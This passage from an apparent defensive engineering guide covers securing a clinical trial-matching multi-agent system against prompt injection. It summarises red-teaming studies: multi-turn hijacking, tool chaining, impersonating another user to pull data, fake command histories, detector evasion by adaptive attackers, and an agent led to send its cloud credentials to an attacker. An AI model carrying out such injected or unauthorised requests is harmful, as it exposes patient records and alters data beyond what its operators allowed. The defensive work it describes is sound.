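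A validator is the safest fix for the $20,000 limit in Howe's own agent, and an even simpler one. Howe recommends validators, which are pieces of ordinary code that check a value before the program uses it. Comparing an amount with 20,000 needs no language model, so a user's claim that an invoice is urgent cannot change the result.

### How prompt rules hold up under attack

Paul and Nandy attacked a six-agent system that analysed company filings. It had a coordinator and five specialists, which handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Each agent's system prompt already included an instruction to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy used 14 types of attack, with 50 texts for each, and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

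Three types of attack went through the user's input to the coordinator. Instructions to override the system prompt succeeded in 22% of attempts, text formatted to look like a system message in 18%, and attempts to redefine the task partway through in 16%. Each type was tried 50 times, so these rates represent 11, 9 and 8 successes, which are too close to rank the techniques. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded much more often, at 43% overall. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one type of attack.

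Each rate is the highest among three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so the figures are high even for a typical system of that time. However, the attack texts didn't change during the test. The testers had reworded texts that failed in early rounds, but a real user who keeps adapting to the agent's answers could do better. The study also can't show how much the prompt rules stopped, because every baseline run included them and the rates only measure what got past them.

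#### Redirection over many turns

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against users who adapt their attacks. The benchmark has 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments. One model plans the attack, another writes each message based on the agent's last answer, and a third judges whether the attack has succeeded.

Two of its five attack types start with the user. In intent hijacking, the attacker has up to seven turns to persuade the agent to do the harmful task, using invented roles and justifications. In tool chaining, the attacker breaks the task into tool calls that each look harmless and requests them one at a time, over up to 20 turns. Jiang and colleagues also repeated both attacks after adding safety reminders to the system prompt, one of the few direct measurements of the effect of extra instructions. The table gives the attack success rates.

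| Model | Intent hijacking | With reminders | Tool chaining | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 6.9% | 73.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 10.3% | 95.9% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 24.1% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 20.7% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 39.3% | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 41.4% | 96.3% | 81.5% |

The reminders cut intent hijacking by roughly half on the weakest models and by about three quarters on the strongest. They were far less effective against tool chaining, which still succeeded in most attempts on every model. This would make sense if the reminders work by making the model check requests more closely for harm, since no single request in a chain looks harmful.

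In the trial matcher, a precise rule might work better than a general reminder, because the forbidden edit is a single call to the update tool and can be recognized by the field's name, however innocent the conversation before it. A chain of requests would be more dangerous if each step were permitted, for example if a user collected details about one patient after another through separate matching requests.

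The remaining attack types reach the agent through content it reads or through its memory, and their success rates varied widely between models. Gradually shifting an agent's objective with planted text succeeded in 5.3% of attempts against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 92.2% against Qwen-3. A single planted message got GPT-5.1 to carry out an extra harmful task in about 2% of attempts, while a series of planted messages raised that to 21.5%. Neither the single message nor the series worked on Claude.

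All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably resist better. The benchmark may also overstate their resistance, because Jiang and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when it acted as a monitor. A change from type 1 to type 2 diabetes would probably not have qualified.

#### Requests that are wrong only because of a policy

Customer service is closer to the trial matcher, because a request is often harmless in itself and wrong only under the company's rules. The τ-bench benchmark simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and gives the agent a written policy and tools that change bookings and orders. A shop's policy might let customers cancel only within 24 hours of purchase or before the order ships.

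*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) attacked agents of this kind with CRAFT, a system of agents that study the policy, pick out the parts relevant to the attacker's goal, and plan the conversation before it begins. In one example, CRAFT misled the airline's agent into modifying a basic economy reservation, which the policy did not allow. The paper concludes that effective attacks on such agents combine knowledge of the policy with reasoning and advance planning. A developer who tests the trial matcher only with well-known jailbreak texts would therefore miss the more realistic attacker, a member of staff who knows the rules and has a story that seems to fit them.

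Howe's questions about approval criteria served the same purpose as FinBot's first exercise, which was to learn the rules before trying to get around them. Keeping the system prompt secret is a weak defense, since every helpful refusal reveals part of a rule. It's better to assume that users know the table. A check in code works just as well when users know about it, because knowing that the update tool accepts only one field doesn't help anyone write to another.

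### Training models to rank instructions

Telling a model in the prompt that the developer's instructions outrank the user's does little by itself. In earlier tests reviewed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority hardly helped. The review suggests that a model needs extra training to follow such an order reliably.

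The basic method is to train the model on examples in which two sources give conflicting instructions, so that it learns to follow the source with higher priority. A typical order puts the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any tool output. Some researchers also add a learned marker to each piece of input text to show which source it came from. Others use small programs to check whether an answer follows the right instruction, which lets them produce training examples in bulk.

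OpenAI reports that this training raised the score of GPT-5 Mini, a small model, on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95 out of 1. The training slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older model, o1, in ordinary conversation, from 0.71 to 0.66. It didn't make the model refuse more in general. The model's score on one test for needless refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00, and its score on another barely changed.

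The examples used in training matter too. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into goals and constraints, and find that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no conflicts between goals. Training two mid-sized open models on such conflicts improved their handling of a wide range of real-world tasks not included in training, and adding the examples to existing sets also helped. The receptionist's message arguably creates this neglected type of conflict, because it gives the agent a second goal rather than asking it to break a rule about how it matches patients.

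Howe's invoice agent would still be exposed even if it ranked instructions perfectly by source. The developer set both the limit and the goal of speed, so ranking by source can't settle a conflict between them.

It has another limitation in a multi-agent pipeline, where instructions come from more sources than the usual three or four levels distinguish. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a number to each instruction and telling the model to follow the higher-numbered one when two conflict. The program around the model can assign the numbers according to where each piece of text came from, and one message can contain parts with different numbers. In the trial matcher, the coordinator's assignment could then rank below the clinic's rules, and an email that a doctor pasted into the chat could rank below the doctor's own words, if the program could tell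 where the email began. This still doesn't enforce the ranking, because the model could fail to follow the numbers.

### What the newest models achieve

AI companies now test their models for prompt injection before release and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI reports user attacks, in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI, separately from attacks in content. Most of the attacks come from GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as a model trained to find weaknesses in other models automatically.

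The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, calculated by subtraction where a source gives the share resisted. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures for the cheaper GPT-6 models come from *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report on their system card by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

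| Model | Attacks by users | Attacks in content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Luna, which OpenAI gives to ChatGPT's free users, was about 20 times as likely as Astra to follow an instruction hidden in content. This is another reason not to use a cheap model for the web-search agent.

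The published figures for Anthropic's models cover attacks placed in content. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a harder test by the security company Gray Swan, which gives the attacker up to 15 attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0%. OpenAI reports rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this kind of test.

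Comparisons between companies are risky because their figures can measure different things. In VentureBeat's example, an earlier OpenAI score of 0.963 was the share of known attacks that a model resisted, while an Anthropic figure of 31.5% was an adaptive attacker's success rate per attempt. Google's model card for Gemini 3 mentions prompt injection but gives no figure.

OpenAI's results for user attacks are very different from the 97% that Ying and colleagues measured for instructions added to a user's input, probably because OpenAI tests requests that conflict with an existing instruction. In the other test, the model had little reason to treat the added task as forbidden. If so, a clear rule in the system prompt now makes a large difference. Without a rule against editing other fields, the receptionist's request doesn't conflict with any instruction, so the finding that Astra resists 99.99%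 of user attacks doesn't apply to it. Nor does the finding apply to a request that appeals to one of the developer's own goals.

A low rate also counts for less against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Luna's rate of 0.21%, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At Astra's 0.01%, the chance would be about 10% in 1,000 attempts. These estimates are rough because real attempts aren't independent. A wording that has failed will usually fail again, and one that works can be reused. GPT-Red also supplies attacks for training the models, so they may resist its style of attack better than attacks from other sources.

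The Astra card also reports a test of a rule given as instructions, this time without a deliberate injection. Agents worked in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. Some had instructions that included a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra, OpenAI's best model at the time, had a much lower rate without the policy, and the policy reduced it only from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI designed the scenarios to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

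## Checking and cleaning user input

Instructions in a prompt take effect only once a model is reading the message. The clinic can also check the message before any agent receives it. Checks range from a form with no free text to a trained detector that blocks only messages that resemble an attack. Stricter checks are more reliable, but users lose much of the convenience of asking in ordinary words.

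### Forms and typed fields

With a fixed form, a user picks a patient from one menu and a condition from another, and the program puts these choices into a template to make an instruction for the coordinator. The receptionist can't ask for a new diagnosis, because no combination of choices produces that instruction, and a doctor can't paste in an email with hidden instructions. The program has to check the values again on the server, since a user with some technical skill can submit values that aren't in the menus.

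The form also prevents a nurse from searching for trials that accept patients already on insulin and don't require weekly visits, unless the developer planned for both conditions. If nearly all requests follow the same pattern, staff may not mind this limit, and the coordinator may not need to be a language model.

Typed fields are a little looser. The program accepts whatever value the user types, as long as it passes a rule. For example, a patient number must belong to a record that the user's login can open, and a trial's registration number must have the registry's format. There is still no field that accepts the edit request. The doctor with the invitation can enter the trial's number instead of pasting the email, and the web-search agent can then look up the official entry.

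Any field that accepts free text weakens this arrangement. FinBot takes invoices as structured records, yet players redirect its agent through the description field. A notes box on the clinic's form would have the same weakness if the program pasted its contents into a prompt. A form also doesn't protect against hostile text on the web pages that the search agent reads.

### Sorting free text into permitted kinds

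A clinic that wants to keep free text can assign each message a request type from its table of intended tasks, such as a trial search, a match for one patient, or "anything else". A language model usually does the sorting, and the program accepts only those labels from it. A hostile message can still mislead the model, but it can only cause a wrong label.

One label isn't enough for the receptionist's message, which asked for both a match and a correction. If the sorter labels it a match, the correction is passed on too. If the sorter labels it "anything else", her trial search doesn't run. It works better if the sorter also extracts the patient number and the condition, which the program checks like typed fields and passes on without the original wording. The correction is left out because no field holds it, and the program can notify her of this. The nurse's wish to avoid weekly visits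 would be left out for the same reason.

Sorting input by topic is much weaker than sorting it by action. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a Cornwall travel assistant, built by the consulting firm, that had a supervisor agent behind a topic filter. The assistant refused to give a user a recipe but supplied it when the user made it part of a hotel booking. DeepKeep, a security company, then attacked the assistant through its public interface and got it to insert fake records and add a column to the hotels table. A topic filter on the trial matcher would let through a request to change a diagnosis, because the request is about patients and trials.

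### Length limits and removal of suspicious text

Paul and Nandy included a length limit in their checks to stop very long messages from pushing an agent's standing instructions out of the model's context window. A limit also leaves less room for hidden instructions in pasted documents. But the receptionist's request is two sentences long, so no usable limit would stop it, and a tight one would stop a doctor from pasting in a referral letter.

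Removing suspicious phrases works poorly. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a simple keyword and pattern matcher as a baseline for trained detectors. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in their main test set and flagged 23% of harmless prompts in a set about security and related topics. Clinic staff seldom write about security, but they do write things like "ignore the earlier referral", which resembles the phrases these matchers look for.

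Deleting words from clinical text can be worse than refusing the message. If a filter removes "ignore" from a sentence, the sentence may then mean the opposite, and the user may never learn that the agents received altered text.

A model could instead rewrite each message in neutral language. As with SPLX's fitness coach, this may remove a crude attack but let through one designed to survive the rewriting. A rewriter has to preserve what the user means, and the receptionist wants to correct the diagnosis, so it would probably keep her request and phrase it better.

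### Why cleaning works for SQL injection

Many developers think of input cleaning because of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. It works on programs that build a database command by joining their own text to the user's. A quotation mark in the right place can end the user's value early, and the database then treats the rest of the user's text as part of the command. The reliable remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command with placeholders:

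`UPDATE patients SET trial_matches = ? WHERE patient_number = ?`

The database receives the command and the two values separately. The command's meaning is already fixed, so the database can only store or compare the values, no matter what characters they contain.

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that treating the two attacks as alike is dangerous. A SQL query can use placeholders to keep user input separate from commands, but a language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions and the user's words as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts each next token from everything before it. Developers can put tags around outside content or train the model to give it less weight. These measures make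 attacks less likely to succeed, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data.

David C concludes in a post that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting what an attacker can gain by confusing it. It also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword a request.

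Researchers have tried to build something like the placeholder by training a model to take instructions from one marked part of its input and treat the other part as data, a method known as structured queries. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* reports that the method significantly reduced the success of some injections in initial tests. However, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke StruQ, a defence of this type, in every case they tried. They used an adaptive attack, meaning they revised it against the particular defence it faced.

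Developers can still parameterise what a model sends to its tools, as IBM points out. The trial matcher's update tool should do this so that stray characters in a value can't alter the database command. Parameterising wouldn't stop the receptionist's edit, because "Type 2 diabetes" is a well-formed value that the database would store correctly.

### A request with nothing to clean out

Suppose the clinic let records clerks change diagnoses through the trial matcher, and a clerk typed the same message as the receptionist. A filter that receives only the text must treat both messages the same way, so it either blocks the clerk or lets the receptionist through. Better training can't change that, because the requests differ only in whether the sender is allowed to make them.

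In the system as designed, nobody may change a diagnosis, so a sorter could stop both. It would do so by applying a rule about actions, not by detecting suspicious wording. OWASP advises developers to check whether the person submitting a prompt is authorised for the requested action. That check requires the user's login and a list of permissions, which a text filter doesn't have.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters usually miss fully developed attacks in text from outside, because recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Similarly, a filter can't judge the receptionist's honesty from her message, because the evidence on whether patient 2041 has type 2 diabetes is in the laboratory results.

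### What trained detectors catch

A trained detector is a classifier, usually a small model, that scores text by how closely it resembles known attacks. The program flags anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. Detectors are popular because they leave free text unchanged and don't require changes to the agents.

Paul and Nandy applied a detector, a length limit and a format check to every message entering or leaving an agent. The success rate of attacks through user input fell from 19% to 8.4%, and the detector flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. The same checks worked much better on tool outputs, where the success rate fell from 43% to 9.5%. A likely reason is that the detector separates instructions from data, which helps less with user messages because they, unlike search results, are supposed to contain instructions.

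Milliman reports a better result for DeepKeep's filter, which blocked 94% of attacks on the Cornwall assistant and 4% of legitimate requests. DeepKeep both attacked the assistant and supplied the filter, and the report doesn't give the number of messages, so these figures are best treated as a favourable case.

A detector can score well on standard tests and still raise many false alarms. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how many attacks a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Yet it blocked about 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of these prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on examples the researchers had written, but most false alarms on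 the public prompts remained.

The clinic would probably see fewer false alarms on its ordinary messages. Two of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged at most 0.2% of harmless medical questions and answers. Both flagged about 25% of legal texts, though, so a clinical trial's consent form pasted in by a doctor might be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

A detector's scores on one test also poorly predict its performance on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on text that agents receive from their tools, which for the trial matcher would include web pages about trials. The table gives results for five of them. AgentDojo simulates work with email, travel, banking and messaging, τ-bench is the customer-service benchmark, and BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and code. The first two columns of figures show how often a detector at its normal setting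 would interrupt a harmless task. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
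| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 labelled texts from BIPIA, which largely explains the difference. The harmless texts PIGuard flagged included a tool's message confirming a password update. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although the agent-style training data that Liu checked contained no attacks from either one. Liu recommends testing a detector on the agent's own traffic and counting the tasks it would interrupt. For the clinic, that would mean running a few weeks of real requests and fetched pages through each candidate detector.

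The attacks most like the receptionist's request, in which a planted instruction asks for an unrelated but harmless task, were also the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them, though again on the benchmark it had been trained on. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other approach Liu compared caught more than 20%.

### Detectors against attackers who adapt

All these figures come from fixed sets of attacks. A hostile employee can reword a request after each refusal, and detectors then perform far worse. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues got past three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) in more than 90% of attempts, and past PIGuard in 71%. Entrants in a competition of over 500 people also beat the detectors, with 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

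The automated attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which the clinic's staff would not. Most of the tests also used text planted in content rather than typed by users. The results are still discouraging, because a text classifier works the same way on both. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", mainly good for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Bedrock's guardrail stopped every attack in Unit 42's test, but the set of attacks was fixed, so the result doesn't show how well the guardrail would stop attacks adapted to it.

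In reply, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the problem and proposed RETA, which trains a model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's task. The table gives average attack success rates against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. MetaSecAlign is an earlier defence that trains the model to ignore instructions in data.

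| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign (trained model) | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA (trained model) | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard was no better than having no defence. Slightly more attacks succeeded with it than without it, but the difference was only four attempts out of 240. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

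RETA's result is impressive, but stronger attackers might do better against it. Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign in 96% of attempts, compared with 12.5% in RETA's evaluation. RETA also assumes that the user's task is trustworthy. That assumption makes sense when the attack comes from a hostile web page, but in the receptionist's case the edit is part of the user's task, so RETA's reasoning step would allow it.

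Other tests suggest that checking actions is more reliable than checking text. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a text-based defence stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The successful adaptive attacks changed the task or the format of the answer, for instance by getting the model to write a haiku. None of these got past a separate boundary that determined which actions the system could authorise.

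*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one set-up that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily find a known secret in an answer. It has no comparable way to recognise a wrong diagnosis, but it can easily check the name of the field that an agent is trying to change.

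More capable models still need such checks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models without external filters. The most robust, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the strongest attacker in only 66% of scenarios.

### What false alarms cost

A false-positive rate of 2.3% sounds low, but Paul and Nandy's system passes 15 messages between agents in one run and checks every one. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run contains at least one false alarm is

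1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁵ ≈ 0.29

At that rate, the detector would flag about 12 requests a day at a clinic that makes 40 harmless ones. To keep flagged runs to 1%, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.07% of messages.

Errors within a run are probably not fully independent, because the messages share a subject and often a format. If one harmless message confuses the detector, others in the same run may too, so false alarms cluster in fewer runs. Liu's figures allow a rough check. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo, where a task has about 3.5 outputs on average. If errors were independent, about 70% of tasks would contain a false alarm, but the measured figure was 59.8%. The estimate of 29% for a 15-message run may therefore be somewhat high, but it is much closer to what users would experience than 2.3%.

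Checking only the user's message would bring the rate back down to 2.3% of runs but leave fetched web pages unchecked. The clinic could instead run a detector on both and use ordinary format checks elsewhere. A format check that compares a patient number with the database gives no false alarms if the database is correct. Messages between agents also need other safeguards, because text that looks acceptable may still carry an unauthorised instruction.

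### Where to check, and what to do with a flagged request

In LangGraph, the first check belongs in the program that starts the graph, before the message enters the shared state. If a node inside the graph only adds a cleaned copy to the message list, the original stays in the list for every later agent to read. The check also has to come before any router. Every entry point to the system needs the same check, including any API.

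The detector should receive the user's words as typed, before the program inserts them into a template. Shire and Kim reformatted harmless security-related prompts in three ways, including wrapping them in JSON, a data format. Their best detector flagged 81% of the reformatted prompts. These prompts were already prone to false alarms, so the effect on ordinary requests may be smaller.

A separate box for pasted material would help with the doctor's email. It would separate outside text from the doctor's own question, so a detector could treat any instruction in the pasted text as suspicious without applying the same standard to the question. This protection depends on staff using the box, and some will paste the email into the main one anyway.

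The program's response to a flagged request should depend on which check flagged it. When a value breaks a definite rule, the program can report the exact problem, such as that no patient has that number. When the sorter finds that a request is outside the intended task, the program can follow the last row of the clinic's task table, so the receptionist would get her list of trials and the address of the records office.

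A detector's alarm is much weaker evidence. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector performs as well as DeepKeep's did for Milliman. Among 1,000 messages, it would flag about one attack and 40 harmless requests, so an accusing reply would nearly always go to an honest person. The program could instead offer the fixed form, which takes an honest user a minute and doesn't let an attacker enter free text. It shouldn't reveal the score or the phrase that set off the alarm, since either would help an attacker reword the message.

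The program should keep a flagged message out of the saved thread but record it in a log. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed ones can give early warning. Several flags from one login in an afternoon are a stronger warning than any single flag. The log will contain patients' details, so the clinic has to protect it as carefully as the patient records.

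## Limiting what each agent can do

Some improper requests will get past any check on the message, so the clinic also has to limit what a misled agent can do. The usual method is role scoping, giving each agent only the tools, data and fields that its role needs. This applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that every person and program should get only the permissions they need to do their job.

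### Narrowing the tools

A developer could narrow the trial matcher's tools in five steps.

1. List every tool each agent can call, and everything the tool's code can reach. "Search trials" sounds harmless, but if its code can open any web address, a misled agent could use it to send patients' details to a stranger. The code should be able to contact only the trial registries.
2. Remove the tools that a role doesn't need, including any left over from a prototype.
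3. Separate reading from writing. Comparing a patient with entry criteria doesn't require permission to change the record, so the read tool can use a read-only database account, and the one tool that writes can have an account of its own.
4. Narrow each write to named fields. The general update tool gives way to one that can only add to the trial matches field.
5. Limit the rows, which here are patients. The user's own login must open the record, and one request covers one patient.

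For systems already in use, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends generating permissions from logs of what each agent has actually accessed. This is a good way to find permissions that nobody uses, but logs record misuse along with proper use. If they include the receptionist's edit, the generated policy will allow changes to diagnoses, so the developer should compare the policy with the clinic's table of intended tasks.

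### Taking the user's identity from the login

The row limit works only if the program identifies the user correctly. It must take the user's identity from the login session, which the web server creates when someone signs in, and never from text that a model writes.

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Castro and colleagues, 2023) tested the unsafe approach of using the prompt to restrict data access, on a job-listings site with a chatbot that wrote its own database queries. The prompt contained the logged-in user's ID and an instruction to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that returned nothing, but when user 1 claimed to be user 2, its query returned the address in all 30 attempts.

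The prompt contained the right ID throughout, but the model also received the user's claim and acted on it. A tool that takes the user's ID as an argument has the same weakness, because the model fills in the arguments. In a multi-agent pipeline, the coordinator might also leave the user's name out of an assignment, or copy the wrong name from an email that a doctor pasted in.

The program should pass the login directly to the tool's code. LangGraph can pass values to a tool without the model seeing them or filling them in. These values shouldn't go in the shared state, because any node can overwrite any channel there.

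A patient number is different because the user has to supply it. Once the program has checked that the user's login gives access to that record, it should keep the number unchanged for the rest of the run.

### A narrowed tool and the same request

The replacement for the trial matcher's update tool could look like this:

```
# Set by the program before any model runs:
#   session.login     who signed in
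#   session.patient   the one patient this request covers
# Set by the search tool's code:
#   run.trials        trials found during this run

tool note_trial_match(trial_id):     # the model supplies only trial_id
    if not can_open_record(session.login, session.patient):
        return "Refused: this login cannot open the record."
    if trial_id not in run.trials:
        log_attempt(session.login, trial_id)
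        return "Refused: this search did not find that trial."
    add_to_trial_matches(session.patient, trial_id)
    return "Trial noted."
```

The model can't choose the user, the patient or the field. The tool can only add a trial to the list, so a misled agent can't use it to erase earlier matches. It checks the login at every call because a saved thread may resume after the user has lost access to the record.

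Suppose the receptionist sends her earlier message again, asking for diabetes trials for patient 2041 and a change of diagnosis from type 1 to type 2. Her login gives her access to the record, and the models still follow her instructions. The coordinator again assigns the correction to the matching agent, but that agent no longer has a tool for changing a diagnosis. If the model requests the old update tool, LangGraph finds no tool with that name and changes nothing. If the model enters "type 2 diabetes" as the trial's ID, the tool rejects it. In both cases, the diagnosis remains type 1.

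The trial search is less well protected. The coordinator asked for type 2 trials, so `run.trials` contains them. If the matching agent believes the receptionist, it can note one on the record, and the tool will accept it. A doctor who opens the record can at least see a type 2 trial next to a type 1 diagnosis, whereas the original edit hid the contradiction. The program could also prevent the false match by reading the record first and filling in the search condition from it, which would enforce in code the clinic's rule that matching uses the values on the record.

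The coordinator might also tell the receptionist that it has corrected the diagnosis, because the tool doesn't control what the model writes in its reply. The program can reduce confusion by adding its own list of the changes made, along with the address of the records office.

### Where to enforce a limit

The developer can enforce the same limit in several places. The table compares them for the receptionist's edit.

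| Place | What would stop the edit | If the model has been fooled | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model follows the rule | Fails | Any request the model misjudges |
| Agent's tool list | The program has no such tool to run | Holds | Misuse of listed tools; requests to an agent that has the missing tool |
| Tool's own code | The code rejects the field or value | Holds | Mistakes in the code; another route to the same data |
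| Database or cloud account | The database or cloud service rejects the operation | Holds, even if the tool's code is faulty | Harm through operations the account allows |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that AWS and SANS, a security training organisation, both regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions. Both recommend default-deny, which means blocking everything not expressly allowed.

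A tool list limits an agent only if the program checks the list when running a tool. Hiding a tool from the model isn't enough if the tool can still be called, because a user can give the model its name.

The database is the best place for a second copy of the field limit. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, two lines would do it:

```
GRANT SELECT ON patients TO matching_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (trial_matches) ON patients TO matching_agent;
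```

With no other permissions, this account can't change a diagnosis even if the old update tool is still in place. The limit applies no matter who is asking, including the doctor who is allowed to change diagnoses elsewhere.

PostgreSQL can also limit which rows an agent can access by comparing each row with a user name that the program sets for the session. This is safe only if agents can't write their own queries, because a query could change the user name.

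### Chatbots that write their own database queries

Pedro and colleagues tested a chatbot limited only by its prompt. It was built with a 2023 version of LangChain and used a database account that could run any command on any table. With LangChain's default prompt, a request in plain English changed another user's phone number in all 30 attempts. The person making the request didn't need to know SQL because the model wrote it.

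They then added a rule to the prompt against changing data. The model refused a simple instruction to ignore the rule, but a longer message with a made-up record of the same command succeeding earlier worked every time. GPT-4 resisted better than the other models and required more complex messages, but the direct attacks eventually worked on it too.

Pedro and colleagues tried four defences, and none of them stopped all seven of their example attacks:

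- A read-only database account stopped the attacks that changed data but not those that read other users' data.
- Code that rewrote each query to cover only the logged-in user's rows stopped the user who claimed to be someone else. It took about 2 milliseconds per query.
- Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance had the same effect, because the chatbot no longer needed to query the database for it. This becomes expensive if there is a lot of data.
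- A second language model, which looked for planted instructions in query results, caught the attacks that came through stored text. It added about 0.4 seconds per question, and the researchers considered it only a partial defence because an attacker could fool it as well.

The trial matcher can't use a read-only account throughout, because it has one legitimate write operation. PostgreSQL can grant permissions for single columns as well as whole tables. Pedro and colleagues, who used PostgreSQL, describe database permissions as applying only to whole tables, which would be a serious drawback here if it were true.

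The models in this study are long out of date, and current ones would probably recognise the made-up record. They might still carry out the plain request to change a phone number, since the default prompt contained no rule against it. Permissive database accounts also remain in use. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which an outside user with no direct database access works through a chatbot that has full access, and treats it as one case of a broader class of web attacks. DeepKeep's attack on Milliman's travel assistant, which added a column to the hotels table, could work only because the assistant's account had permission to alter tables, which booking a hotel does not require.

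### A default role that covered every agent

A default setting for cloud account permissions can undo the division of tools among agents. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, keeps each agent in its own small virtual machine. The machine can obtain temporary credentials for a role, which determines the agent's permissions on the cloud account.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Zenity published in October 2026. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials from an address inside the virtual machine and send them to a server they controlled. The agent did so, and the credentials also worked outside AWS's platform.

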